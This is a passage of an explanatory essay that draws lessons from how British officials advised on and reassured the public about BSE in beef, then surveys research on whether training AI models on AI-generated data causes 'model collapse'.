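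Industry could influence the questions as well. Richard Kimberlin, an independent consultant and expert on spongiform encephalopathies, sat on SEAC while also working for the Meat and Livestock Commission, a body that promoted British meat. The inquiry found that he had put questions to the committee without telling the other members that the Commission had drawn them up. His colleagues might have wanted to know that before spending their limited time on the questions. This does not mean that the questions were bad or that his answers were biased.

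Officials could also change what the committee had written. In 1990 SEAC drafted a paper on the safety of beef for the Chief Medical Officer. The draft noted that some offal outside the ban had on rare occasions shown low levels of infectivity. It also said, of demands for an absolute guarantee of safety, that "no scientist is in a position to do that at present". MAFF and the Department of Health circulated the paper for suggested amendments, and the final version left out these passages. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone quote the MAFF official who sent it to ministers and assured them that "the most potentially inflammatory pieces of drafting" had gone. Departments have good reasons to comment on a draft, such as correcting errors of fact, but the statements removed here were true.

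The government also had some control over the advice because it chose the advisers. One MAFF official told the inquiry that a ministry that turns to outsiders for credibility then depends on what they find, so "the key to it is setting up the Committee, who is on it", and what it investigates. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue that MAFF excluded experts who might not accept its approach or its restrictions on sharing information.

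The most surprising absence was that of the Public Health Laboratory Service, which was responsible for national surveillance of new and emerging diseases. The Chief Medical Officer for Wales recalled that opposition to involving the service came from fear that its presence "would be tantamount to admitting the possibility of a human health risk".

Even on the animal side, the ministry was slow to ask for help. The Central Veterinary Laboratory waited until June 1987 to contact the neuropathogenesis unit in Edinburgh for help, though Britain's leading experts on these diseases worked there. Rees also blocked an article in the Veterinary Record comparing BSE with scrapie. According to Farrar and Davis, the inquiry thought that publishing it would have led vets to refer more suspected cases.

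Critics outside the system had to make their case in the newspapers. From 1990 two microbiologists at Leeds University, Richard Lacey and Stephen Dealler, argued publicly that BSE might infect people, and in 1992 they predicted a human epidemic by the end of the century. MAFF dismissed them as alarmist. The inquiry described them as serious scientists and concluded that, with hindsight, the public concern Lacey stirred up had been beneficial. Judging by deaths so far, their forecast was much too pessimistic, but they were right that BSE might infect people, a possibility MAFF was playing down.

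### Were the scientists to blame?

The scientists' advice can be defended as sensible given how little data they had. Scrapie was the best-known disease of the type, people had been eating sheep for centuries, and no test or experiment in 1988 could have settled whether BSE was dangerous. The Southwood group also did more for public health on its first day than MAFF had done in 19 months. Phillips was sympathetic, saying in the 2001 talk that the committees "did pretty well" and that the policy was "by no means a disaster", though it had several shortcomings. The inquiry also praised the 1990 decision to set up a CJD surveillance unit in Edinburgh, which later detected the first cases of vCJD promptly. This was a good way to handle a risk thought to be remote, because it gave the government a way to find out if that estimate was wrong.

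Farrar and Davis note a widely held view that the inquiry treated the scientists very lightly and civil servants much more harshly. The scientists' estimate itself was defensible. Although BSE did infect people, a reasonable person in early 1989 could have thought this unlikely. But that doesn't excuse the way the working party presented the estimate. Its members knew that the link with scrapie was a hypothesis, that they were counting on precautions, and that they had held back from a wider ban partly for political reasons. They could have included all of this in the report without new experiments.

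The advisers could be excused for knowing little at first, but by 1995 some of their ignorance was the result of decisions about what to study. Government and the research councils spent more than £60 million on research into BSE, CJD and related diseases between 1987 and 1996, yet some cheap and useful studies were not done. A random survey of the brains of slaughtered cattle would have helped to show how many infected animals were entering the food supply. According to van Zwanenberg and Millstone, the laboratories had the capacity and the cost would have been fairly low, but the first such survey came in 1999, and it covered only cattle already barred from human food.

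### Rules for advisory committees

In his talk, Phillips set out several of the inquiry's rules for using expert committees. Before setting one up, a government should work out which questions it needs answered and how urgently. Lord Montagu's question about eating sick cows, for instance, did not need a committee. The members should be the best experts available, even if some have conflicts of interest, since the best usually do. They should be given a realistic estimate of the time required and should normally be paid unless they are public servants. Phillips also wanted lay members, more dialogue between committees and government, and contingency planning. The government should tell the public what advice it has requested and received, and be willing to say "we are not sure".

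These rules would have helped with much of what went wrong. Publishing SEAC's advice in full would have made it harder to edit out the awkward passages, and a paid committee with a shorter agenda might have noticed that it was answering the wrong question about spinal cords. The rule on conflicts of interest is the riskiest, because it works only if members disclose who is paying them and who wrote their questions. But it would have kept Kimberlin's expertise on the committee, which was probably right.

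Phillips differs somewhat from van Zwanenberg and Millstone on how closely scientists should be involved in policy. Phillips wanted scientists and officials to talk more. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone put more weight on a clear division of labour, in which ministers state and defend the social and economic assumptions, and scientists show how they gathered and interpreted the evidence. They accuse the earlier advisers of going along with an arrangement that protected ministers and flattered the scientists by passing off advice that mixed science with policy judgments as pure science. Their example of better practice is SEAC's later advice on beef sold on the bone, in which the committee set out the likely consequences of several options and indicated which decisions ministers would have to take.

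The International AI Safety Report has a similar division of labour. Governments commissioned it after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The report summarises research on general-purpose AI and its risks but makes no policy recommendations. Governments' nominees comment on drafts, but the writers have the final say over the text, a safeguard that SEAC lacked in 1990.

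That arrangement makes it harder to hide a political judgement inside a scientific one, but it does not ensure that every estimate comes with its assumptions. Saying only that training on synthetic data is safe, or that it ruins models, would leave out the assumptions, as "remote" did. The Rice group's results depended on how much fresh real data each generation of models received, so a useful assessment has to specify the mix of data and whether anyone checks the model-generated part before training on it.

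A panel that makes no recommendations also has a disadvantage. The Southwood group's best advice, to destroy the sick cattle, was a policy recommendation. If the scientists had been limited to assessing the evidence, they would have told MacGregor that they did not know the risk and left the decision to him, although he had already refused to act.

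## Why did official reassurance about beef do harm?

In May 1990 SEAC told the government that "it would not be justified to state categorically that there was no risk" to people from BSE. On 18 June David Hunt, the Welsh Secretary, told the Commons that "there is no risk to public health from eating British beef" (Hansard, 1990). Many of the officials and ministers who gave such assurances seem to have believed that beef was safe. But the assurances made it harder to tighten the rules on meat and easier for abattoirs to ignore them, and when the government changed its mind in 1996 the public felt betrayed.

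### What ministers said

On 15 May 1990, five days after the infected cat was diagnosed, John Gummer, by then the agriculture minister, told MPs in a written answer that the slaughter of sick cattle and the offal ban "fully protect the public from what is a remote and theoretical risk" (Hansard, 1990). He said beef was "perfectly safe to eat" and schools could serve it "with complete confidence". He also said there was nothing to link the cat's illness with BSE or scrapie.

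Gummer mentioned the precautions, so readers could see that the safety of beef depended at least partly on them. But "fully protect" was wrong. According to van Zwanenberg and Millstone, MAFF had chosen to ban the tissues that were easiest to remove and least valuable. Lymph nodes and the nerves in ordinary cuts stayed in the food supply, though they were almost certainly infectious too. Liver, which probably carried lower levels of infection, also stayed because it was worth too much to ban. Government scientists had made sure senior policy-makers knew that the controls would only reduce people's exposure.

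The same month, a Conservative MP, Paul Marland, complained in the Commons that the opposition preferred "to be guided by a bogus professor and a dead cat". He presumably meant Richard Lacey, the Leeds microbiologist. Gummer replied that the public's anxiety was natural, but that people who tried to exploit it should examine their motives (Hansard, 1990).

On 7 June Gummer told the Commons that there was "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe". Scientists had only an absence of evidence that BSE infected people, which is much weaker, particularly for a disease that takes years to appear. SEAC had also advised that it was "not appropriate to insist on a zero risk". Gummer could have used that advice to defend beef honestly, by saying that the risk was probably very small, that the government was reducing it where it could, and that eliminating it would mean slaughtering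 almost every cow in the country.

The best-remembered reassurance of 1990 came when Gummer fed a burger to his young daughter in front of reporters. In Farmers Weekly's *Gummer on menu at BSE Inquiry* (1998), he says he would not have called beef safe unless he had eaten it himself or given it to his children. This is decent evidence that he was sincere, but feeding his daughter the burger gave parents no information about the risk, since a child who caught the disease that way would have looked healthy for years.

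The reassurances continued until a few months before the government's announcement. Sir Kenneth Calman, who had succeeded Acheson as Chief Medical Officer, endorsed newspaper advertisements for the Meat and Livestock Commission that appeared as late as December 1995. Farmers Weekly's *Safe beef 'did not mean zero risk'* reports that he told the inquiry he had serious doubts at the time about MAFF's measures for keeping infected material out of food. He explained that by "safe" he had meant "free from unacceptable risk or harm", just as calling someone a safe driver doesn't mean they will never have an accident.

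Regulators often use "safe" in Calman's sense. But people know roughly how often drivers crash, while readers of a beef advertisement had no similar idea of the risk from BSE. Even by Calman's definition, beef was safe only if the controls worked, and he doubted that they did.

### Why cheap precautions became awkward

Once ministers had said that the public was fully protected, any new rule was likely to make people ask why it was needed. In February 1990 the Institute of Environmental Health Officers, whose members enforced the slaughterhouse rules, warned MAFF that workers were contaminating the meat on cattle heads with brain, because they split the skull to remove the brain before cutting off the meat. The institute suggested cutting off the meat first.

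Banning the existing practice would have cost very little. Agriculture ministers had "qualms" about it and thought MAFF should ban it, but their civil servants talked them out of it. A senior official in the Meat Hygiene Division told the food minister that new regulations "would fuel debate on BSE generally" and lead to demands for similar action on spinal cords. He said that the industry and the export trade would suffer badly if abattoirs could no longer split the spine, and that people would then start asking about nerves and lymph nodes, which nobody could remove.

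The official was probably right that one concession would lead to demands for another. Gummer made a similar argument in public on 7 June, when he returned from negotiations in Brussels over French, German and Italian bans on British beef. "As soon as one accepts a non-scientific answer," he said, according to Hansard (1990), "there is no reason not to accept another such answer." He promised to take further measures if scientists asked for them. But three weeks earlier he had presented the offal ban as a precaution "which goes beyond the scientific advice". If the government could go beyond the advice once, it needed another reason to refuse to do so again.

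Cost would have been a good reason to reject some precautions. A minister who admits that some risk remains can say that changing the order of two cuts is worth the trouble and that slaughtering the national herd is not. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue that MAFF would have found precautions easier to introduce if it had been open about this trade-off. Because it claimed that beef was completely safe under the existing rules, it could not publicly weigh one small reduction in risk against another. It had to either defend those rules as sufficient or concede that they never had been.

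The same difficulty applied to gathering evidence. In the June debate Labour's agriculture spokesman, David Clark, asked for random sampling of slaughtered cattle to measure how widespread BSE was. Gummer replied, in general terms, that Clark kept proposing things that scientific committees had advised against or had wanted to drop to free resources for other work. There may have been a case for spending the money on other research, but the results of a survey might also have been hard to reconcile with the assurance that beef was "perfectly safe".

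### "A bit of window dressing"

The offal ban worked only if thousands of people in abattoirs applied it carefully every day, but MAFF was insisting that it was not scientifically necessary. A representative of those who enforced the rules later told the BBC's *Panorama* that they were given the message that "there probably wasn't a problem anyway", so the ban was perhaps "a bit of window dressing".

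Removing a spinal cord completely takes time, and an abattoir manager who has heard the minister describe the danger as theoretical has little reason to slow down the line for it. In unannounced visits in 1995, inspectors found 48 per cent of abattoirs breaking the rules. Nobody can say how much of this was due to the reassurances, because abattoirs also had a financial reason to break the rules, but the official message must have made enforcement harder.

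Official reassurance also misled the government's own advisers. David Tyrrell, SEAC's first chairman, told the inquiry that scientists had endorsed the 1990 assurances because they believed the controls were keeping high-risk material out of food. According to Farmers Weekly's *Government ‘misled’ scientists over BSE controls*, the committee did not realise until 1995 that the controls were failing, after BSE kept appearing in cattle born after the 1988 feed ban. Meanwhile, people in the abattoirs took those same controls lightly, partly because the authorities had vouched for beef.

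### March 1996

By the announcement in March 1996, the public had heard for most of a decade that beef was safe to eat. The BSE Inquiry found that the government had not concealed the growing evidence against the comparison with scrapie, but had never told people that its view of the danger was changing. Some official statements also omitted the condition that beef was safe only if everyone observed the precautions. People therefore concluded that BSE could not infect them at all, and the inquiry considered this a significant reason for their "feeling of betrayal".

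Over the next 12 months the market for British beef fell by an estimated 36 per cent in real terms. This includes both lower sales at home and the loss of exports, which van Zwanenberg and Millstone put at £700 million a year. (Cleeland's figure of £650 million for the entire industry must be based on a narrower measure.) A legal ban caused most of the export loss, and some shoppers would have given up beef after such an announcement even if ministers had been candid beforehand. The reassurances were therefore not to blame for the whole fall, but they had plainly not protected the industry.

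The damage extended beyond confidence in beef. In *Science and Society* (2000), a House of Lords committee said public confidence in scientific advice to government had been badly shaken, and gave BSE as the main example. This was the committee's judgement, not a measurement of trust before and after the announcement.

### Did the government lie?

The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers* reports the BSE inquiry's findings that the government believed the risk was remote, was "preoccupied" with preventing alarm, and made a mistake in running a campaign of reassurance. The inquiry said the campaign's "object was sedation". The Independent reported Lord Phillips as saying that after the first six months there had been "no concealment of information" but "a failure to give the public a balanced picture about risk".

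The officials' fears were reasonable. Three of Britain's largest European customers banned its beef in 1990, without scientific grounds in Gummer's view, and MPs told him that the industry was worth £253 million in Wales and some £300 million in Northern Ireland. An official who is fairly sure that a food is harmless, and expects a frank statement about it to put thousands of farmers out of business, will be tempted to say that there is no risk when there is a small one.

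But foreign governments banned British beef despite the reassurances, because they wanted a precaution as well as an assurance. To get the bans lifted, Britain also had to agree not to export beef on the bone from farms with recent cases of BSE. Clark asked whether British shops would now sell beef that it would be illegal to sell to the French. Gummer answered that British cutting rules already protected people at home better, so the extra restriction was needed only abroad.

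The finding that nobody lied is convincing for statements about the safety of beef, because saying something false that you believe is not lying. It is less convincing for what ministers said about the evidence. Gummer claimed "clear scientific evidence" a few weeks after the government's own committee had advised that nobody could rule out a risk. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone go further than the inquiry and say that policy-makers repeatedly claimed a certainty they knew they did not have. Gummer may have thought, as Calman later did, that "perfectly safe" was a fair summary of "remote", but the public still heard a claim that the scientists had not made.

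### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

The policy of reassurance was based on the assumption that people would panic, or stop believing the government, if it admitted how little it knew. Psychologists have since tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants read a plain figure on a subject such as immigration, and others read the same figure with a statement of its uncertainty. The second group noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the statement used words instead of a numerical range.

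This is only partly encouraging for BSE. In 1990 nobody could have given a credible range for the number of people who might die, so Gummer would have had to express the uncertainty in words, which did worse than numerical ranges.

Other experiments are closer to what happened in 1996 because they include a change in the evidence. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *The negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, showed 328 British adults a government announcement about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked. One group read a confident version and the other a version that admitted uncertainty. After everyone received conflicting information, trust and willingness to be vaccinated fell further in the group that had read the confident version. Dries and colleagues (2024), in *When evidence changes*, likewise found that admitting uncertainty at the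 start protected trust when a finding was later revised.

These were short online studies, and the participants had less at stake than parents who had been giving their children burgers for years. Even so, the results suggest that a confident claim gains little trust at first and loses more if it proves wrong. Someone advising the public on model collapse has the same reason to avoid an unqualified yes or no.

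### The hard case: vaccines

Manufacturers grew some vaccines in materials taken from cattle, such as calf serum. Injection transmits diseases like BSE more efficiently than eating does, so officials took the possibility of contamination seriously. In 1989 the medicines regulators asked manufacturers to find safer sources, but they let doctors keep using existing stocks during the changeover and did not publicize the problem. They were afraid that parents would refuse to vaccinate their children.

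They had good reason to be. In the 1970s, publicity about a supposed link between the whooping cough vaccine and brain damage had cut uptake in Britain from about 80 per cent of children to about 30 per cent, and large epidemics followed. A family can replace beef with chicken, but a child who misses a measles vaccine has no substitute for it and can infect other children.

The inquiry nevertheless favored openness. It reasoned that vaccine scares, like food scares, grow when people believe the government is withholding information, and that the public can respond sensibly if officials are open about their doubts.

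The best test of this reasoning is a set of experiments on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes by Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), whose title gives the result: *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance either, and it left people less trusting of the health authorities and more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. So the inquiry was right about trust but too optimistic about behaviour. Some parents probably would have refused vaccination, and some children might have caught measles or whooping cough as a result.

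There was also a practical argument for openness, which was that the secret was unlikely to keep.

The argument against keeping quiet about the vaccines is stronger for a long delay than for a short one. Keeping quiet for a few weeks while manufacturers replaced the most doubtful stocks might have prevented some refusals. Over several years, with BSE in the news, officials risked a much larger loss of confidence if parents learned from a newspaper what the vaccines had contained. They could have announced the change of suppliers as they made it, and explained why measles was far more dangerous to a child than the remaining doses.

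## Does training on AI output make models worse?

Training on AI output can make models worse, but how much depends on what else they learn from. When each model learns only from the output of the one before, quality falls, and researchers have proved that this decline is unavoidable in simple cases. The harm is usually limited and levels off if developers keep their older human-made data and add model output to it. Researchers have used "model collapse" to describe both kinds of result, which explains much of their disagreement.

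### A worked example

Suppose a researcher measures the heights of 100 people and fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, to them. The curve has an average and a variance, which measures how widely the heights spread around the average. It is a very simple generative model, because the researcher can draw made-up heights from it. Under replacement, the researcher draws 100 made-up heights, throws the real ones away, fits a new curve to the made-up ones, and repeats the process.

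Each round loses a little variety. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, measures the spread around the sample's own average, and a sample always lies a bit closer to its own average than to the true one. With n heights in each round, every round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n. For n = 100, that is a loss of 1 per cent per round, too small to notice. But after 100 rounds only about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰) of the original variance is left, and after 1,000 rounds almost none is.

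The textbook correction, dividing by n − 1 instead of n, keeps the expected variance constant from round to round. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. This happens because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and the product of random factors that average 1 still tends to shrink. For example, if the factor is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5, one round of each multiplies the variance by 0.75. The average across runs stays constant because a few runs reach a huge variance while nearly all the others shrink toward zero.

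Under accumulation, the researcher keeps the original 100 heights and adds each new batch to the pile before fitting the next curve. Ott (2025) calculates the effect in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich. At step k, the newest batch makes up only 1/k of the pile, and the expected variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/(nk²). With n = 100, that is 0.99 at the first step, 0.9975 at the second and 0.9999 at the tenth. Because the losses shrink so quickly, the expected variance levels off at sin(π/√n)/(π/√n) of its original value, which is about 98 per cent here. This happens even though 99 of every 100 heights in the pile come from a model by the hundredth step.

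### Why rare cases disappear first

A case that makes up one in 1,000 of the data has a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of 100. If it is missing, a model that estimates probabilities by counting will give it a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back. A case that makes up one in ten has about a one in 38,000 chance of being missed. Over many generations, the more common cases vary in frequency and eventually disappear too, until only one is left. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early model collapse. In late collapse, the output looks little like the original data and often has much less variety.

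The bell curve loses its extremes in a similar way. With 37 per cent of the variance left, the share of heights more than three of the original standard deviations from the average falls from one in 370 to about one in 1.4 million, while the share within one original standard deviation rises from 68 to 90 per cent. Someone who checked a handful of outputs would see ordinary heights and might think the model had improved. In a medical model the missing cases could be unusual diseases, and Shumailov and colleagues note that rare events often matter most to marginalised groups.

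Small samples are the main cause of these losses, but not the only one. A model may be too simple for the data, like a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps, or the training procedure may introduce its own bias. Developers also often generate text using settings that favour likely words, because the result reads better. *FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) points out that with such settings even a perfect model would produce too much of what is common.

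This kind of bias can reduce variance much faster than chance does. If the settings keep 90 per cent of the variance in each generation, about 35 per cent is left after ten generations, roughly what the researcher with the 100 heights had left after 100 generations. A bigger sample does not help, because the bias is the same at any size. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) summarises earlier proofs that under replacement the variance collapses whatever the model's capacity, while accumulation can keep it stable in the long run.

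### The early experiments

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They first fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial collection the same size as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that collection and repeated the process for several generations. They ran the whole experiment five times.

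The researchers measured each generation's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. It rose from 20 to 28 when they kept no original data, but only slightly when they mixed a random 10 per cent of the original data into each generation's training. The model scored 115 before it had any training on the articles, so even the later generations had learned a good deal from machine-written text.

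The sample outputs show more deterioration than the scores do. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled architectural history, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The models often repeated themselves, so the researchers tried penalising repetition. The resulting models did even worse, and their perplexity doubled compared with the original.

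This was good evidence that the effect occurs in language models as well as in bell curves, but weaker evidence about commercial AI. OPT-125m was tiny even then, and no developer would train a new product only on Wikipedia continuations generated by its last one. The team also generated text with beam search, a method that looks for the most probable continuation, which may have caused some of the decline.

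The Rice group's 2023 paper on image generators had already compared three training loops. In the "fully synthetic" loop, each model trained only on pictures from earlier models, and quality or variety fell. In the "synthetic augmentation" loop, every generation also trained on the same fixed set of real pictures, which delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Only the "fresh data" loop prevented it, provided each generation got enough new real pictures. The group also found that choosing the better-looking pictures for training kept quality up for longer but made variety fall faster.

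### What changes when developers keep the old data

Developers do not usually throw away their old data when a new model comes out. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared replacement with accumulation. They trained series of small language models on short children's stories, and ran similar tests on image and molecule generators. The models got worse with each generation when new data replaced the old, but stayed about as good as the first when new data was added to the old. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in the language experiment, so these experiments show whether a series of models drifts away from its starting point, but not whether human writing has something that machine writing lacks.

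Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, in which a model learns to predict a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Ott extends it to the case where each generation faces new questions. Suppose there are d inputs, T examples in each generation, and random noise of variance σ² in the answers. Under replacement, the expected test error after n generations is

nσ²d / (T − d − 1),

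so it grows by the same amount every time, without limit. With ten inputs, 100 examples and σ² = 1, the error is 0.11 after one generation and 11 after a hundred. Under accumulation the error after a hundred generations is still below 0.18, and it never goes above that.

Replacement and accumulation differ in how much weight each generation's errors carry. A model fitted to another model's output keeps the first model's error and adds its own, so its squared error is about twice as large. Under replacement, the squared error then grows to three times the first model's, then four, and so on. Under accumulation, the second batch is only half the data, so its error counts for a quarter (one half squared). The third counts for a ninth and the fourth for a sixteenth. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 times the first model's squared error. *Universality of the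 π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) showed that the same limit applies to many other kinds of statistical model.

Accumulation is closer to what happens on the web, where old pages mostly stay up while new ones appear. It is still an idealisation, because a developer that prefers recent pages, or drops old ones to save computing time, is partly replacing old data with new.

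### How much harm can 1 per cent do?

A few months later, *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) reported that even a very small share of synthetic data could do lasting damage. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues later cited that share as 1 per cent, and Ott cited it as 0.1 per cent. The result seems to contradict the finding that a dataset can be 99 per cent synthetic without much harm.

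The heights example shows why both can be right. Suppose the true average height is 170 cm, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and a faulty model generates heights that average 172 cm. If 1 per cent of a sample comes from the model, the sample's average will tend towards 170.02 cm. Nobody could detect that 0.02 cm error in a sample of 1,000 heights, because chance alone moves the average by about 0.3 cm. But the chance error shrinks as the sample grows, while the model's error stays the same. Beyond about 250,000 heights, the model's error is the larger of the two, and collecting more data of the same mix hardly helps.

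Dohmatob and colleagues proved something similar for regression. With any fixed share of faulty synthetic data, a model eventually stops improving as its training set grows. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that error does not grow without limit over the generations when data accumulates. The two results are compatible, because error can stop falling without starting to rise.

The first question has the higher financial stakes for AI companies, which spend enormous sums on larger models and datasets because they expect the models to keep improving. Dohmatob and colleagues also found that larger models can be harmed more, up to a point. But the damage depends on how faulty the synthetic data is as well as on its share, and their analysis assumes that the faulty source never improves. In the heights example, an error of 0.02 cm would matter only with a quarter of a million measurements. If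 the source improves along with the models, the limit on their performance rises too.

### What counts as collapse?

By 2025 the literature contained eight definitions of model collapse, some of them in conflict, according to Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*. Several of the authors had worked on the accumulation paper, so they were not neutral, but the complaint is easy to check. The researcher who keeps all the old heights gets a different verdict from each of these definitions:

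- If collapse means that variety disappears, there is none, because about 98 per cent of the variance remains.
- If it means that error grows without limit, there is again none, because the error has a ceiling.
- If it means that the expected distance from the original data grows with every generation, as in the Rice group's definition of MAD, the process qualifies. The distance does keep growing, by smaller and smaller amounts.
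- If it means doing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of real data, the process fails badly. After 100 rounds the pile holds 10,000 heights. The expected squared error in the average is about 160 times what 10,000 real heights would have given.

Shumailov and colleagues proved that, under replacement, the expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the original data goes to infinity. Ott proved that in any one run the distance settles to a finite value with probability 1. These results could support opposite headlines, but they are consistent, because a few extreme runs drive up the expected value. A developer gets only one run, so Ott's result is arguably closer to what they would experience, though the variance still vanishes in that run.

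Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic versions of model collapse mostly depend on conditions that real developers avoid. They say a realistic test should let the total amount of data grow, add synthetic data to real data instead of replacing it, and let the real share fall over time. Their argument is persuasive about the most dramatic predictions, such as models that end in gibberish, but less reassuring about rare cases, which a model can lose while its average scores hold up. Losing rare cases is probably the kind of collapse that matters to someone deciding whether a model is safe to use in a hospital.

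### Theory in 2026

Earlier proofs that fresh real data prevents collapse mostly assumed either that developers discard older data or that they can tell real data from synthetic, which they often can't do on the open web. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) dropped both assumptions. In its model, every generation adds a new batch of data, part real and part generated, to all the earlier data and fits a normal distribution to the whole set without distinguishing real from generated.

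They found that the fitted curve approaches the truth in the long run exactly when a certain sum over all generations is infinite. Each generation's batch adds one term to the sum, which is the real share of the batch multiplied by the batch's share of the pile so far. Any fixed real share is enough, even 1 per cent. With batches of equal size, the real share can even fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough. A share that shrinks like 1/log t, where t is the number of the generation, meets the condition, but one that shrinks like 1/√t does not.

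The fitted curve may take a very long time to get there, though. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, learning is about as fast as with real data alone. Above half, it slows, eventually severely. If 90 per cent of each batch is synthetic, the model's arithmetic implies that halving the squared error in the average takes about 32 times as much data, instead of the usual twice as much. Turgeman and Tirer found a similar pattern when they repeatedly trained an image generator with different shares of real pictures. They conclude that detecting synthetic data or obtaining more real data is still worthwhile.

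Turgeman and Tirer's result seems to allow more synthetic data than an earlier one in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, where Seddik and colleagues (2024) calculated that the synthetic part may have to be exponentially smaller than the real part. But Seddik and colleagues wanted every later model to stay very close to the first one, while Turgeman and Tirer only require the models to become that close eventually. A company releasing a product next year would care more about Seddik and colleagues' requirement.

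Both papers follow a single line of models, but on the web, many companies' models train on one another's output. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, draw this as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output. They use the strict definition of collapse, which compares the result with training on the same amount of real data. Suppose model A trains only on its own output, and model B trains on A's output and on a stable source such as human data. A collapses, and so does B, because it keeps taking in A's errors along with the good data. If A had some access to a reliable source, directly or through other models, neither would collapse in the long run.

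So in theory a developer could manage its own data carefully and still be harmed by someone else's carelessness. In practice, people would probably stop using model A as it deteriorated, and its output would become scarce. Ott applies similar reasoning to the whole field and regards results like these as a worst case, because companies test new models before release and don't ship one that is worse than the last, and users mostly publish text from the better models. This argument is fair as long as the tests measure what is getting worse.

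Some theoretical work is more optimistic. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* studies learners that teach each other in a chain, as people do with language, and predicts that their data can settle into a stable, well-organised form. The networks it studies are much simpler than commercial models. The predicted outcome could also involve some of the loss seen in collapse, because a language can become more regular by losing its exceptions.

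### Ways to limit the damage

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) says developers can counter model collapse by keeping a high share of real data, using watermarks (hidden statistical marks in a model's output) to find and remove synthetic data, or changing the training method so that it resists drift. How well anyone can filter out AI text is a separate problem. The paper also lists warning signs to monitor: the most frequent words become more probable, the number of distinct phrases falls, and performance on rare names and topics drops early. These signs are easy to measure and would show a loss of variety that an average score might not reflect.

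Xie and Hu describe collapse as generally irreversible, with recovery "nearly impossible". That is true of a line of models that has only its own output to learn from, but a developer that has kept its old data and models can go back to them. The results on fresh data also suggest that a damaged line can recover, though slowly.

A newer training method, from Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues, builds on their observation that a language model gives unusually high probabilities to text it wrote itself. The method skips any word to which the model already gives a probability above some threshold, such as 90 per cent, so the model learns mainly from words that are harder to predict. They tested it on small Llama and Gemma models over six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier data and the researchers added one new portion of human text, so the share of real data fell from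 100 per cent to about 15 per cent. With the method, the models could train on 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they began to fail. The threshold has to be chosen carefully, because setting it too low in a bell-curve version of the test made the variance explode.

The same experiments are relevant to ordinary training because the team could not reliably produce collapse in fewer than six stages, even though each stage rewrote the old data, which is harsher than only adding to it. But the models were small, and six generations is not many for a commercial model family.

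Checking a model's output before training on it can do more than slow the decline. Suppose a model gets 60 per cent of its mathematics problems right, and a checker passes 90 per cent of the correct solutions and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Of every 100 solutions, 54 correct ones and four wrong ones get through, so the next model trains on data that is 93 per cent correct. Ott's survey lists this kind of filtering among the promising remedies, along with methods that rewrite only parts of a human text. But the checker tests for correctness, not variety, so if the model solves nearly every problem the same way, unusual solutions can still disappear even though they are correct.

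In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang and colleagues (2025) report a large set of training experiments. When there was plenty of data, training on about one third model-rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text could reach the same quality five to ten times faster than training on ordinary web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text. Textbook-style material that a model had written from scratch did worse, and showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. The difference between the two kinds of synthetic text makes sense, since a rephrased page still gets its content from a person. The experiments covered only one generation of training, so they don't show what happens when later models rephrase the rephrasings.

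### What developers report

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori et al., 2024) reports that when Meta trained its largest model of the time on the model's own programming answers, the model did not improve and sometimes got worse. Meta then had software run and test the generated programs, and fed the errors back to the model so that it could correct its work. With that check in place, the company generated about a million programming dialogues for training. Meta thus solved the problem in an area where a computer can check whether an answer is correct.

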